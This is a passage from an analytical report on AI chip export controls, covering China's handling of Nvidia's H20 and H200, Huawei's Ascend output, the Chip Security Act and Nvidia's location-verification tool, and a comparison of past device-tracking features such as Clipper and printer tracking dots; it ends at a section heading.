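- In early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, two people told Reuters, whose report appeared as AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

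Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each by then. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion it reported for its data center business.

On November 17 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's refusals are one plausible cause. Pressure in Washington is another: CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) described heightened scrutiny of the company's Chinese sales. In December 2026 a Chinese company could not count on either government to let it obtain an H200.

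### How real the alternative was

Huawei's Ascend line is China's main domestic substitute for Nvidia's chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, was "vastly more capable" than the H20 in computing power but somewhat behind it in memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. China therefore gave up relatively little by refusing an H20 when it could make an Ascend chip to replace it.

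Huawei had difficulty making enough Ascend chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates that it produced 800,000 in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 880,000 of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips, and Nvidia's to about 23 million, so Huawei's share is under 4 percent. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, also estimated 4 percent for 2026, even though it assumed Huawei would make two million chips.

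Estimates of individual chips vary more. Tom's Hardware placed the Ascend 950PR, a 2026 model, between the H100 and the H200, whereas Epoch AI gives its close relative, the 950DT, roughly half the H100's speed. Part of the gap arises because the Ascend chips can calculate with very short numbers that the older Nvidia chips do not handle natively, and look better in comparisons that use them.

Huawei's supply was also less domestic than it appeared. According to Epoch AI, the 910C used processor dies made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, much of it from stockpiles that should run out in 2026. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, is the scarce part. If Huawei used only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

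Chinese companies could not buy most of Nvidia's worldwide output, so comparing domestic chips with that total makes them look like a worse alternative than they were. The relevant comparison is with the chips Washington would allow. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100 and more memory, so the 600,000 held in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power of everything Huawei will make in 2026. Beijing was turning down a very large amount of computing power. The 910C had sold out by late August, and domestic chips still could not fully replace the H200, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with demand.

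Chinese companies had other ways to get computing power, which probably made it easier for Beijing to refuse imports. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), some apparently used Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, and every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on chips that the US bans from export to China. Access to chips abroad may not last, because new US rules issued on November 16 bar advanced American chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely.

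### Security or industrial policy

Another explanation is that China made the backdoor claim to promote its own chips. The regulator acted just after the H20 became available again, when Huawei had a chip that could beat it. China's treatment of the H200 is stronger evidence. The H200 is also an Nvidia chip, of the same generation as the H20, so a regulator convinced that Nvidia's chips contained a kill switch should not have let ByteDance and Tencent import any. Yet Beijing seems to have let in limited numbers when its AI companies ran short. Analysts interviewed for *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the aim was to ease a training bottleneck temporarily while keeping the focus on self-sufficiency. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, also thinks that Beijing would rather build up demand for its own chip industry, according to Technopolis News.

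If the plan was to promote Chinese chips, it appears to have worked, at least in market share. According to Park in *The Great Decoupling*, the investment research firm Bernstein projected that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market would fall from 39 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2026, with Huawei at about half. American export limits also account for some of the decline.

Security is still a plausible motive for China's restrictions. Hidden trackers, a bill on location checks and a sudden export ban would make any government nervous about a foreign supplier. Limiting imports can also be a security measure, because if Washington disabled American chips or stopped selling and supporting them, China would lose less if it owned tens of thousands than if it depended on a million. But a government promoting Huawei would also restrict imports, so the motive can't be determined from the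 import figures. A published test that a foreign chip could pass would have suggested that security came first. The main motive was probably self-sufficiency, which for Beijing is partly a security goal, and the alleged backdoor was a convenient reason to pursue it.

Chinese companies do not seem to have shared the regulator's alarm. They asked for more than 400,000 H200s, and by late October a quoted price for an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China was roughly triple its level a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). They knew the chips better than the regulator did and would have been the first to suffer from a remote shutdown. But a company mostly worries about keeping up with its competitors, and a kill switch that Washington saved for a war would hit all of them at once, so none would fall behind the others.

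## Location checks on exported AI chips

When China's regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in July 2025, it pointed to American lawmakers who wanted location checks on exported chips. Their bill, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in Congress in May and still has not passed, but Nvidia has built its own location check. The company offered it to customers as an option in December 2025, and on November 30, 2026 it announced that neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) based outside the United States would have to use it.

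Location checks are meant to detect smuggling. A buyer in a permitted country can buy chips legally and then send them on to China, and Nvidia and the US government may never find out.

### What a reply time reveals

Location verification usually relies on timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 800 km there and back, so the chip is at most 400 km from the server.

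This distance is an upper limit, and the chip is often much closer. Cables rarely run straight, and the equipment that passes traffic along adds delays, so a chip 100 km away on a slow connection might also take 4 milliseconds to reply. Somebody holding a smuggled chip can delay its reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal arrive sooner. Radio links and some newer fibers carry signals at nearly the speed of light in empty space, about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious checker would use that figure, and a 4-millisecond round trip would then put the chip within 600 km.

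Using several servers narrows the area where the chip could be. If two servers 600 km apart each get a reply from the chip in 4 milliseconds, it must be within 400 km of both, which leaves a lens-shaped area about 200 km wide and 530 km long. A third server off to one side would cut away part of the lens.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so a very small unexplained delay is enough to spoil an estimate.

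Such a check could not identify the building a chip is in, but export rules mostly concern countries. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. A chip that responds to a Singapore server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away by fiber and at most 1,500 km away by any route, so it cannot be in Hainan. Timing is less useful near a border. Hanoi is under 150 km from China, so with a delay of 1.5 milliseconds, the check could not rule out China even for a chip that had never left Hanoi.

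The reply also has to come from the right chip, or any nearby computer could answer in its place. In a reliable check, the chip signs each reply with its own secret key, and the server sends a new random number each time so that nobody can reuse an old reply. If a smuggler extracted the key, a computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shanghai. The method therefore depends equally on accurate timing and on a device identifier that nobody can copy.

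A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet. The server would then get no response, but the chip could also be broken, in storage or behind a new firewall, so someone would have to check in person.

### The evidence of smuggling

Most of the recent public evidence consists of suspicions and press reports. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that the US government suspects Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was an Nvidia partner, of helping China obtain restricted chips. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reported that federal investigators were looking into whether chips had been unlawfully rerouted, and that the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian firms.

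Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on November 12 amid national-security concerns and returned 11 days later. Two House committees interviewed him on December 1. On December 3 he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee, where members of both parties asked him about smuggled chips and Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In his opening statement, the chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, said that Chinese-owned companies were reportedly receiving diverted American chips and that, separately, Chinese developers were reportedly using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of having "repeatedly lied" to justify his sales to China.

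Location checks address only the first of Scott's problems. A chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents remotely would pass every check, because it is where it should be. The Commerce Department's November rules deal with remote use, as would another bill, the Remote Access Security Act. Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies, fearing tighter restrictions, were trying to rent more Nvidia computing power abroad. The checks would matter less if renting remained possible, because renting is easier than smuggling.

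None of this gives a reliable count of smuggled chips, so it is hard to tell how much a location check would achieve. But the case for a check does not depend entirely on that count. In 2025 American officials were hiding trackers in shipments, which works only for shipments they already suspect. A check on every exported chip would also cover shipments they don't suspect.

### The Chip Security Act

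Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on May 15, 2025, with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored a companion bill in the Senate. *Chip Security Act* (2025), the text Huizenga's office published, argued that security mechanisms might help detect smuggling and so allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to partner countries.

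The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, summarizes the original bill as making location verification a condition of export. The committee's version instead requires a "chip security mechanism", and timing is only one of several that would qualify. A July 2025 draft held by the House Rules Committee had already included on-site audits among the permitted mechanisms.

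In June 2026 Huizenga offered a further version as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) lists what would count:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the buyer is supposed to keep the chips
- periodic statements that every chip is accounted for, from an American company that keeps continuous control of the chips, or from another company that the Secretary of Commerce finds reliable
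- timing checks (the amendment calls them "ping-based") through a trusted server, using software or firmware
- any other method that the Secretary decides can show with significant confidence that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

The second option favors American firms. An American cloud company with its own data center in Malaysia could vouch for its chips and avoid timing checks. A Malaysian competitor would have to persuade the Secretary that it was reliable, or accept audits or pings. The Secretary could also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

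The deadlines have slipped since 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the committee's version of the bill with the original. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, quotes the committee's text at length, so readers can check the comparison.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a basic mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
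| Companies must report failed checks and tampering | Within 180 days | Rule within one year | Rule within one year, reporting optional |
| First review of stronger mechanisms | After one year | After two years | After two years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Secretary must | Secretary may | Secretary may |

The June version is also looser than the March one about how far the requirement applies. In March it applied "to the maximum extent practicable". In June it applied only as far as it was consistent with recommendations that the Commerce Department would send to Congress within 210 days of the law taking effect, which lets the department shape its own obligation. If the law took effect in December 2026, the basic mechanisms would be due by December 2027, but the stronger ones might not be due until the end of 2030.

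Rehman assumes that pressure from the chip industry caused the delays. That is plausible but unproven, since agencies also ask for more time to write technical rules.

Her other main complaint is about the audits, which the bill calls "periodic". An operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment first, and she points out that nuclear inspectors rely on surprise for this reason. An operator with smuggled chips would presumably prefer scheduled audits to pings, so the bill's effect depends heavily on which mechanism the Secretary chooses.

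In its cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expected the Commerce Department to need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. Ten people could not track Nvidia's exports by themselves, so most of the checking would fall to chip makers and their customers. The office also expected the law to lead to penalties for very few additional people.

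### Kill switches and records in the June text

Under the June amendment, the law does not direct the Secretary to require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A geofence stops a product from working outside a permitted area. Under the same clause, the law does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that would need physical changes to the hardware, and it does not apply to chips inside the United States. Gaming cards are also exempt because the requirements apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centers.

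The clause is weaker than a ban because it covers only what the law orders the Secretary to do, and does not expressly forbid the Secretary to choose a kill switch. Another line preserves all the department's other powers under export law. The later reviews of stronger mechanisms must also look at ways of preventing "unauthorized use" of the chips, which goes beyond locating them. But each review must consider whether a method would slow the chips or introduce new vulnerabilities, and the Secretary must give priority to limiting risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity. A court might well take the clause as evidence that Congress did not want kill switches, though a foreign buyer would still have reason to be nervous.

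The amendment would also let the Secretary record the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and require companies to supply this information. Rehman wants this to be compulsory, partly because the records could later help verify an international treaty on AI. That would be a new use for a register meant to catch smugglers. Most function creep happens after a system is built, but here a supporter is openly proposing it before the register exists.

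One provision would require the Secretary to assess every year how competitive foreign chips are, and would let the Secretary waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American companies. A waiver would need several findings, including that other export powers had not dealt with a sufficient volume of foreign chips free of the requirements, and 30 days' notice to Congress. The drafters evidently expected that some customers might switch to foreign chips. Huawei's limited output makes a waiver on these grounds unlikely for now.

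### The defense bill

The quickest route into law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress passes nearly every year. The House approved its version on July 22 by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk, while the Senate's version was still stalled. By November 12, a proposed package of amendments to the Senate bill included requirements for chip security mechanisms and a ban on exporting certain very powerful chips to countries of concern, according to Mollenkamp (2026), in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*.

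The Megaspeed affair helped the bill's supporters. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on November 12 that Congress was developing a consensus on limiting China's access to advanced chips. On December 3 Scott signaled his support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Scott's committee had wanted the measures in the year-end package, so his backing removed one obstacle.

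Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump might dislike the chip measures but would find it hard to veto the defense bill over them, because he wants the money for defense and the Iran war. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was as much as a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. The odds for the Chip Security Act alone are probably lower, because Steinhauser wants the measures to pass and "a couple" need not include location checks. As of early December the act was not law, and negotiators had yet to settle the final text.

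### Whether the checks are feasible

Supporters present the bill as a modest anti-smuggling measure in a race with China. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026), which endorsed the bill the day before the committee vote, described the contest as a "global AI arms race". People worried about AI risk, such as Rehman and Steinhauser, also support it, though Rehman considers it too slow and too lenient.

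The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body for American chip companies, including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, however, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had worked with him on the technical questions and that their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarized the magazine's report.

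Foster is a sponsor of the bill, so he has an interest in making it look practical. His account is still believable, because Nvidia had been offering customers an optional location check since the previous December. Less than three weeks after the interview, the company announced that it would make the check compulsory for a whole class of customers, which it probably would not have done if it thought the check infeasible.

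The association may have had a fair point about other companies, since a check that works on Nvidia's chips may not exist for theirs. It could also have meant that the checks would not stop a determined smuggler. Nvidia's tool runs on the machines of customers who agreed to install it and have little reason to tamper with it, so its present use does not show whether the check would hold up against somebody with a stolen chip, a laboratory and a few months. Huizenga's amendment would have the Commerce Department estimate the cost of defeating such checks on a large scale. That estimate would be more useful than further argument over whether the checks are "infeasible".

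### Fleet Intelligence, from optional to compulsory

Nvidia introduced its free tool Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as an optional install for customers, and made it generally available in May 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool checks whether a chip is at an authorized location using the server's telemetry (the readings a machine reports about itself) and communication delays.

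Nvidia increased the pressure to use Fleet Intelligence in stages. Before its November announcement, it reportedly required cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring program if they wanted official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). A company could still decline and go without the status. On November 30, Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, but gave no starting date. Its stated purpose was "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

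The tool lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses the results in its audits, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. A neocloud in Malaysia that installs the tool therefore helps produce evidence about its own compliance for a foreign government.

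In August 2025 Nvidia stressed that its monitoring software worked with the user's knowledge and consent. Neoclouds will still know about the software, but they must now consent to it if they want to do business with Nvidia. This falls well short of the remote shutdown that China's regulator alleged, since the tool reports where a chip is and nothing suggests that it can turn one off. But Nvidia decides who gets the next shipment, so a customer whose chips fail the check could lose future supplies even if its current chips keep running.

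The timing made commercial sense. Nvidia made the announcement the day before Huang's interview with the House committees, as part of a package that included a new chief compliance officer who would report to Huang and the board. The company also said it would apply the new remote access rules worldwide and had "confidence in Congress" to decide which chips could go to countries of concern. Bloomberg, which Stanciuc cites, called this a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. Nvidia may have concluded that a law was coming anyway. If so, already running its own check would make the Commerce Department more likely to accept a software check and not ask for something more intrusive. A sincere wish to stop smuggling would also explain the announcement, but probably not its timing.

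Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) by the end of November. That is a small share of the millions of AI chips Nvidia makes each year. Some operators may have joined to get partner status, so the figure does not measure voluntary demand.

Customers have had only days to respond. Martin noted that the changes would affect Nvidia's resellers in Malaysia and Singapore, including International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that set up its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia earlier in 2026. Neoclouds cannot easily refuse, because their customers come to them for Nvidia's chips. Honest operators may even find the tool useful for showing regulators or lenders that their chips are where they should be.

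The neocloud accepts Nvidia's condition on behalf of the companies that rent its chips, and these tenants may never see the contract. Seyfferth (2026), in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*, advised German readers on what data the service collects and what tenants should clarify. The telemetry matters more to tenants than the location check, because a data center's location is rarely a secret. If the telemetry includes how busy each chip is, whoever receives it could work out when a tenant was training a large model. A foreign monitoring requirement might also conflict with European data protection laws. Huizenga's amendment would have the Commerce Department plan for this by allowing flexible approaches in countries with such laws, but Nvidia's requirement does not depend on the amendment passing.

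## How well each factor explains the outcomes

Congress has not passed the Chip Security Act, and Nvidia has not said when its compulsory location check will start, so neither has an outcome to explain yet. Nobody has shown that the H20 contains the functions China's regulator suspects, and the British order to Apple awaits a full hearing. Without these four cases, twelve older features remain to compare. Newag still denies that it locked its trains, but the case is worth keeping because few others involve a feature buyers did not know about.

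A question mark in the table means that a reasonable person could give a different answer.

| Feature | What sponsors kept from buyers | Outsiders can use it | Opt-in | Stated purpose promised owners a benefit | Buyer alternatives | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | How the cipher worked | Yes | No | Yes | Yes? | Withdrawn |
| Intel's processor serial number | Little | Yes? | No? | Yes | Yes? | Withdrawn |
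| Intel's server inventory number | Little | No | Yes? | Yes | No? | Accepted |
| IMEI, read by networks | Little | Yes | No | Yes | No | Accepted |
| Phone identifiers, read by apps | Who collected them? | Yes | No? | No? | No? | Modified |
| India's Sanchar Saathi order | The order itself? | Yes? | No | Yes | No | Withdrawn |
| Tracking dots in printers | Everything? | Yes | No | No | Yes? | Tolerated |
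| Phone activation lock | Little | No? | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | Accepted |
| Keurig's pod check | Little? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Modified |
| Deere's repair software | Which faults needed a dealer | Yes | No | No? | No | Modified |
| Newag's train locks | Everything? | Yes? | No | No? | No? | In dispute |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Little | Yes | No | Yes? | Yes? | Withdrawn |

None of the five columns separates the accepted cases from the withdrawn ones by itself. Many of the answers in the table are also uncertain, with 25 of the 60 carrying a question mark.

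### The doubtful answers

"Everything" slightly overstates the secrecy of the printer dots, because Xerox told German buyers of one model about the mark. The press had covered Keurig's pod check before the launch, yet some households learned of it when the machine rejected a pod. Phone owners could find out that their phones had identifiers but had no practical way to learn which advertising networks were collecting them. India sent its order to manufacturers privately, although the app would have been visible on every phone. The whole Newag row depends on Dragon Sector's account of the software.

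It is doubtful that owners controlled Intel's serial number, because a program could read it before the switch to turn it off took effect. Normally only the owner's password lifts Apple's activation lock, but Apple's servers enforce the lock, so owners depend on Apple's policy. In India, officials and press reports disagreed about whether owners could delete the app.

Strictly speaking, Intel's processor serial number was not opt-in, because it was on after every restart until software switched it off. But Nextgov reported that Intel eventually agreed to work with computer makers to turn it off at the factory, and buyers of those machines started with the number off. Whether the server inventory number is opt-in depends on the firmware. Android asked for permission before an app could read the IMEI, whereas any iPhone app could read the UDID. The activation lock comes on with Find My, so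 many owners probably turned it on when they wanted Find My for another purpose.

The answers about purpose are weakest where the sponsor never made a clear promise. Developers said that reading phone identifiers spared people from registering, a small benefit that nobody had announced as the purpose. Deere's appeal to safety could include the farmer's safety. Newag said that a "safety system" had stopped the trains but did not explain what it protected. Nvidia promised gamers a better chance of getting a card but promised miners nothing.

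Buyer alternatives caused the most trouble, with eight doubtful answers out of twelve:

- People who wanted encryption in 1993 could use PGP for their files and email, but AT&T had recalled the encrypted phone that competed most directly with Clipper.
- AMD sold processors without a serial number throughout, but became a close rival to Intel only in the second half of 1999.
- AMD's server processors now have an almost identical inventory number. A buyer in 2013 may have been able to avoid it.
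- A phone owner could refuse to install an app, but could not easily tell which apps read the identifier.
- EFF's testers saw no yellow dots from some Oki and Samsung printers, but could not exclude some other mark.
- Few Samsung phones had an activation lock in 2013, though the major makers all offered one within about two years.
- Few companies build trains for the Polish market.
- Miners could buy older or rival graphics cards, if they could find any during the shortage.

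Keurig is the only case with a firm "yes".

### Secrecy

Intel's serial number and the printer dots were both unique numbers that outsiders could use. Intel announced its number, and privacy groups called for a boycott five days later. The printer makers said almost nothing, and at least nine years passed before the press noticed the dots. Intel left the number out of its next processor, while the printer makers kept the dots.

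Hiding the dots delayed the protest and seems to have weakened it, since by then the makers had no launch to protect. But the two cases also differ in other ways. Several manufacturers printed dots, governments wanted them to, and the only people known to have suffered were suspected forgers.

Secrecy seems to protect identifiers better than locks, because an identifier can work unnoticed, while people notice a lock's effect the first time it stops them from doing something. When Newag's locks kept trains from starting, the operator knew within days that something was wrong, and researchers found the code within months. Deere's restriction also came to light through successive breakdowns. A printer owner, however, could print for ten years without noticing anything.

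A feature can also be publicly documented and still go unnoticed. Taylor (2011), in *Consumer-Driven Changes to Online Form Contracts*, studied 18 cases between 2000 and 2009 in which American consumers attacked the fine print of online products. In October 2007 a small watchdog site criticized Facebook's terms of service, and nothing happened. More than a year later The Consumerist, a much more popular site, made essentially the same complaint, and Facebook went back to its old terms within days. Intel's inventory number has been in a public manual for years, and people might have objected to it more if Intel had advertised it.

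The IMEI fits worst with the idea that features survive by being hidden. Anyone can display the number on the phone's screen in seconds, and there is still no campaign against it. The US government announced Clipper openly but it failed, although critics also objected to its secret cipher.

### Control

Clipper and the phone activation lock both offered owners better security. Government agents could use the access field in a Clipper phone without the owner's agreement, and critics fought it. Owners ordinarily control activation lock with their password, and the objections to it faded.

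Price complicates the comparison, since Clipper phones were expensive and the lock came free with a phone people were already buying. Still, the table supports the same conclusion. Opponents organized campaigns against five of the ten features that outsiders could use (Clipper, Intel's serial number, the Indian order, the printer dots and Deere's software) and against neither of the two that outsiders could not use.

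Third-party control therefore looks close to necessary for a serious protest, but it is not sufficient. The IMEI is again the worst fit, because it was accepted even though few features give outsiders more power over a product that someone else has paid for. A network can ask for the number at any time and cut the phone off, and in Britain an owner who changes it commits a crime.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 survey of possible controls on AI chips, predicts that the mechanisms with the strongest powers of verification and enforcement will draw the most severe political objections, mainly over privacy and national sovereignty. That prediction fits Clipper but not phone blocking, where owners wanted the enforcement because it was aimed at thieves.

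### Opt-in

Clipper failed and the compulsory IMEI lasted, but this is weak evidence that compulsion helps a feature survive. Clipper was voluntary only in the sense that people could choose not to buy the phone, so by the strict test neither feature was opt-in. The comparison is better evidence of how the availability of alternatives affects acceptance than of how the ability to switch a feature off does.

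India provides a much better comparison because the voluntary and compulsory versions had the same sponsor, purpose and software. Only the compulsory version failed, so having a choice mattered a great deal there, at least to the people who protested.

Experiments generally find that people tend to keep the setting they start with, though the size of the effect varies widely. A sponsor who wants a feature widely used therefore has a reason to make it opt-out, and device owners who share the sponsor's purpose may not mind. Apple turned Stolen Device Protection on by default, apparently without provoking a campaign against it.

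The control and opt-in columns divide all twelve rows the same way. The two features that outsiders could not use, the server inventory number and the activation lock, are also the only two with a "yes" for opt-in. Their acceptance could be due to either factor or to both. A feature that owners switch on themselves but an outsider then controls would help separate the two factors. Trustonic's locks on phones bought on credit come close, but those buyers agree to the lock to get the loan.

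### Purpose

Networks and apps could read the same IMEI on the same phone, so comparing these two uses holds more constant than the other comparisons do. Owners accepted the networks' use, but Apple and Google ended the apps' access to permanent identifiers. Control does not explain the difference, because owners had little say in either use. Secrecy might explain part of it, since it was harder to find out what the apps were doing.

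All three accepted features and all four withdrawn ones came with a promised benefit to owners, so such a promise did little to prevent withdrawal. Shoppers would have gained little from Intel's number, and hardly anyone wanted an encrypted telephone enough to pay for Clipper. Keurig's promise of better coffee does not seem to have persuaded the people whose favorite brand no longer worked.

The Indian order fits this factor worst. Its purpose was much the same as that of phone blocking, which is popular, but the order gave owners only what they could already get by downloading the app. A better version of the factor might be whether owners get a benefit that they want and could not get with less intrusion. That version fits the Indian order, Clipper and the IMEI, but it is easy to improve a factor once the outcomes are known, so it would need to be tested on new cases.

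### Buyer alternatives

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a worsening product by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining and campaigning, which he called voice. Exit was easy for Keurig's customers but not for Deere's.

Hirschman concluded, as quoted in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017), that an easy exit makes people less willing to use voice but makes voice more effective when they do. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman thought this left the overall effect of competition on complaints unclear, so they built a model. In the model, complaining about a drop in quality takes a customer a little effort, and the firm can offer compensation to keep the customer. A firm with few rivals earns more from each customer, so it has more reason to compensate, and customers have more reason to complain.

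The model was tested on several million tweets to or about the seven major US airlines between August 2012 and July 2014. Complaints rose when flights ran late, and rose more at airports that the late airline dominated. Airlines were also more likely to reply to customers from markets they dominated.

The result helps explain why farmers complained so loudly, but not why Deere held out so long, since the model predicts that a dominant firm will be eager to keep such valuable customers. The difference is probably what the customers wanted. Apologizing to one passenger costs an airline almost nothing, but Deere could not give every farmer the full repair tool without risking the parts sales that, according to the FTC, the restriction protected.

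Voice was slow for farmers. The Montana Farmers Union said in a press release, quoted by News From The States, that it had campaigned for more than a decade and had pushed for a repair law in each of the last three state legislative sessions. Raza (2026) reported in *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* that Deere kept arguing it could not monopolize repair services because it did not directly provide them.

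Keurig backed down within about a year, though exit explains less of this than the 23 percent fall in sales of brewers and accessories suggests. Food Business News reported that the chief executive, Brian Kelley, blamed the weak quarter on a complicated launch, the loss of the refillable pod, and the lack of a cheap brewer in the $79 to $119 range. Customers who left over the price were not objecting to the lock. But Kelley could not tell exactly how many had left for each reason, and the company's shares had fallen 9 percent on the news, according to Jed, so Keurig may have responded to every plausible complaint at once.

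Across the whole table, whether buyers had an alternative predicts withdrawal only weakly. Sponsors withdrew three of the six features that buyers could avoid and one of the six that they could not. This difference depends on the doubtful "yes" in Intel's row. "No" would be fair for early 1999, and would change the figures to two of five and two of seven.

India's order is again the worst fit, because phone buyers had no alternative and the order still failed. The government needed manufacturers to carry it out, and Apple and Google refused. Their refusal stopped the order, which a buyers' boycott could not have done. Farmers eventually found a similar source of pressure in the courts.

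### Protest and withdrawal

Campaigners organized against five of the twelve features. Sponsors withdrew three of them (Clipper, Intel's number and the Indian order), modified Deere's software and left the printer dots unchanged. Because protest did not always lead to withdrawal, the two need separate explanations.

Protest seems to depend mainly on third-party control and on people learning something new. Clipper, Intel's number and India's order were news when the campaigns began, and the dots became news when outsiders found them. The IMEI was never news in this way, because most owners have never had a mobile phone without one. Taylor found much the same pattern in online contracts. In 14 of his 18 cases, the product or the disputed term was new or had recently changed. The companies gave way in 11 of those 14 cases, and in only one of the other four.

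The contract cases are an imperfect comparison for device identifiers, because a company can quickly rewrite a contract but cannot remove a number from chips it has already sold. Response times were similar, however. Companies in the contract cases usually responded within a week, and Intel and the Indian government both backed down within five days, though Intel at first changed only the default.

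Campaigns can work without greatly reducing a company's sales. The sociologist Brayden King studied 133 American boycotts of 177 firms from 1990 to 2005. Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, where he worked, reported that share prices fell by an average of half a percent after a boycott was announced, even where consumers did not change what they bought. If the boycott lasted, they fell by an average of 0.7 percent for each day of national coverage. That fits Intel, whose Pentium III sold slightly better than forecast while an insider worried about "the bad rep".

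The abstract of *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* reports that media attention also made concessions more likely, especially if the company's reputation had already suffered. Taylor found that the amount of coverage mattered little once a few stories had appeared, and that which site had started the coverage mattered more. Both findings could be right, because King's paper covered only boycotts that had reached the national newspapers, while some of Taylor's cases were single blog posts.

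The boycotts King considered most likely to work typically drew headlines against a single, high-profile company, according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research. Intel fit that description well, but the printer campaign had no such target. EFF had to ask people to complain to a long list of printer makers, none of which had obviously started the practice.

Counting campaigns also misses quieter resistance. *Resistance in the data-driven society* (2024), an essay on how people resist the collection of their data, lists six tactics: self-defence, subversion, avoidance, literacy, counter-imagination (imagining other ways of organizing technology) and advocacy campaigning. Pentium III owners used self-defence when they switched off the number in the BIOS, Keurig owners used subversion when they followed videos on how to fool the machine, and people who disliked Clipper avoided it.

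Avoidance can help end a feature or help it last. It ended Clipper, which could not survive without buyers. Software that hides printer dots probably helped the dots last, because the people who cared most could hide them.

### Rival explanations

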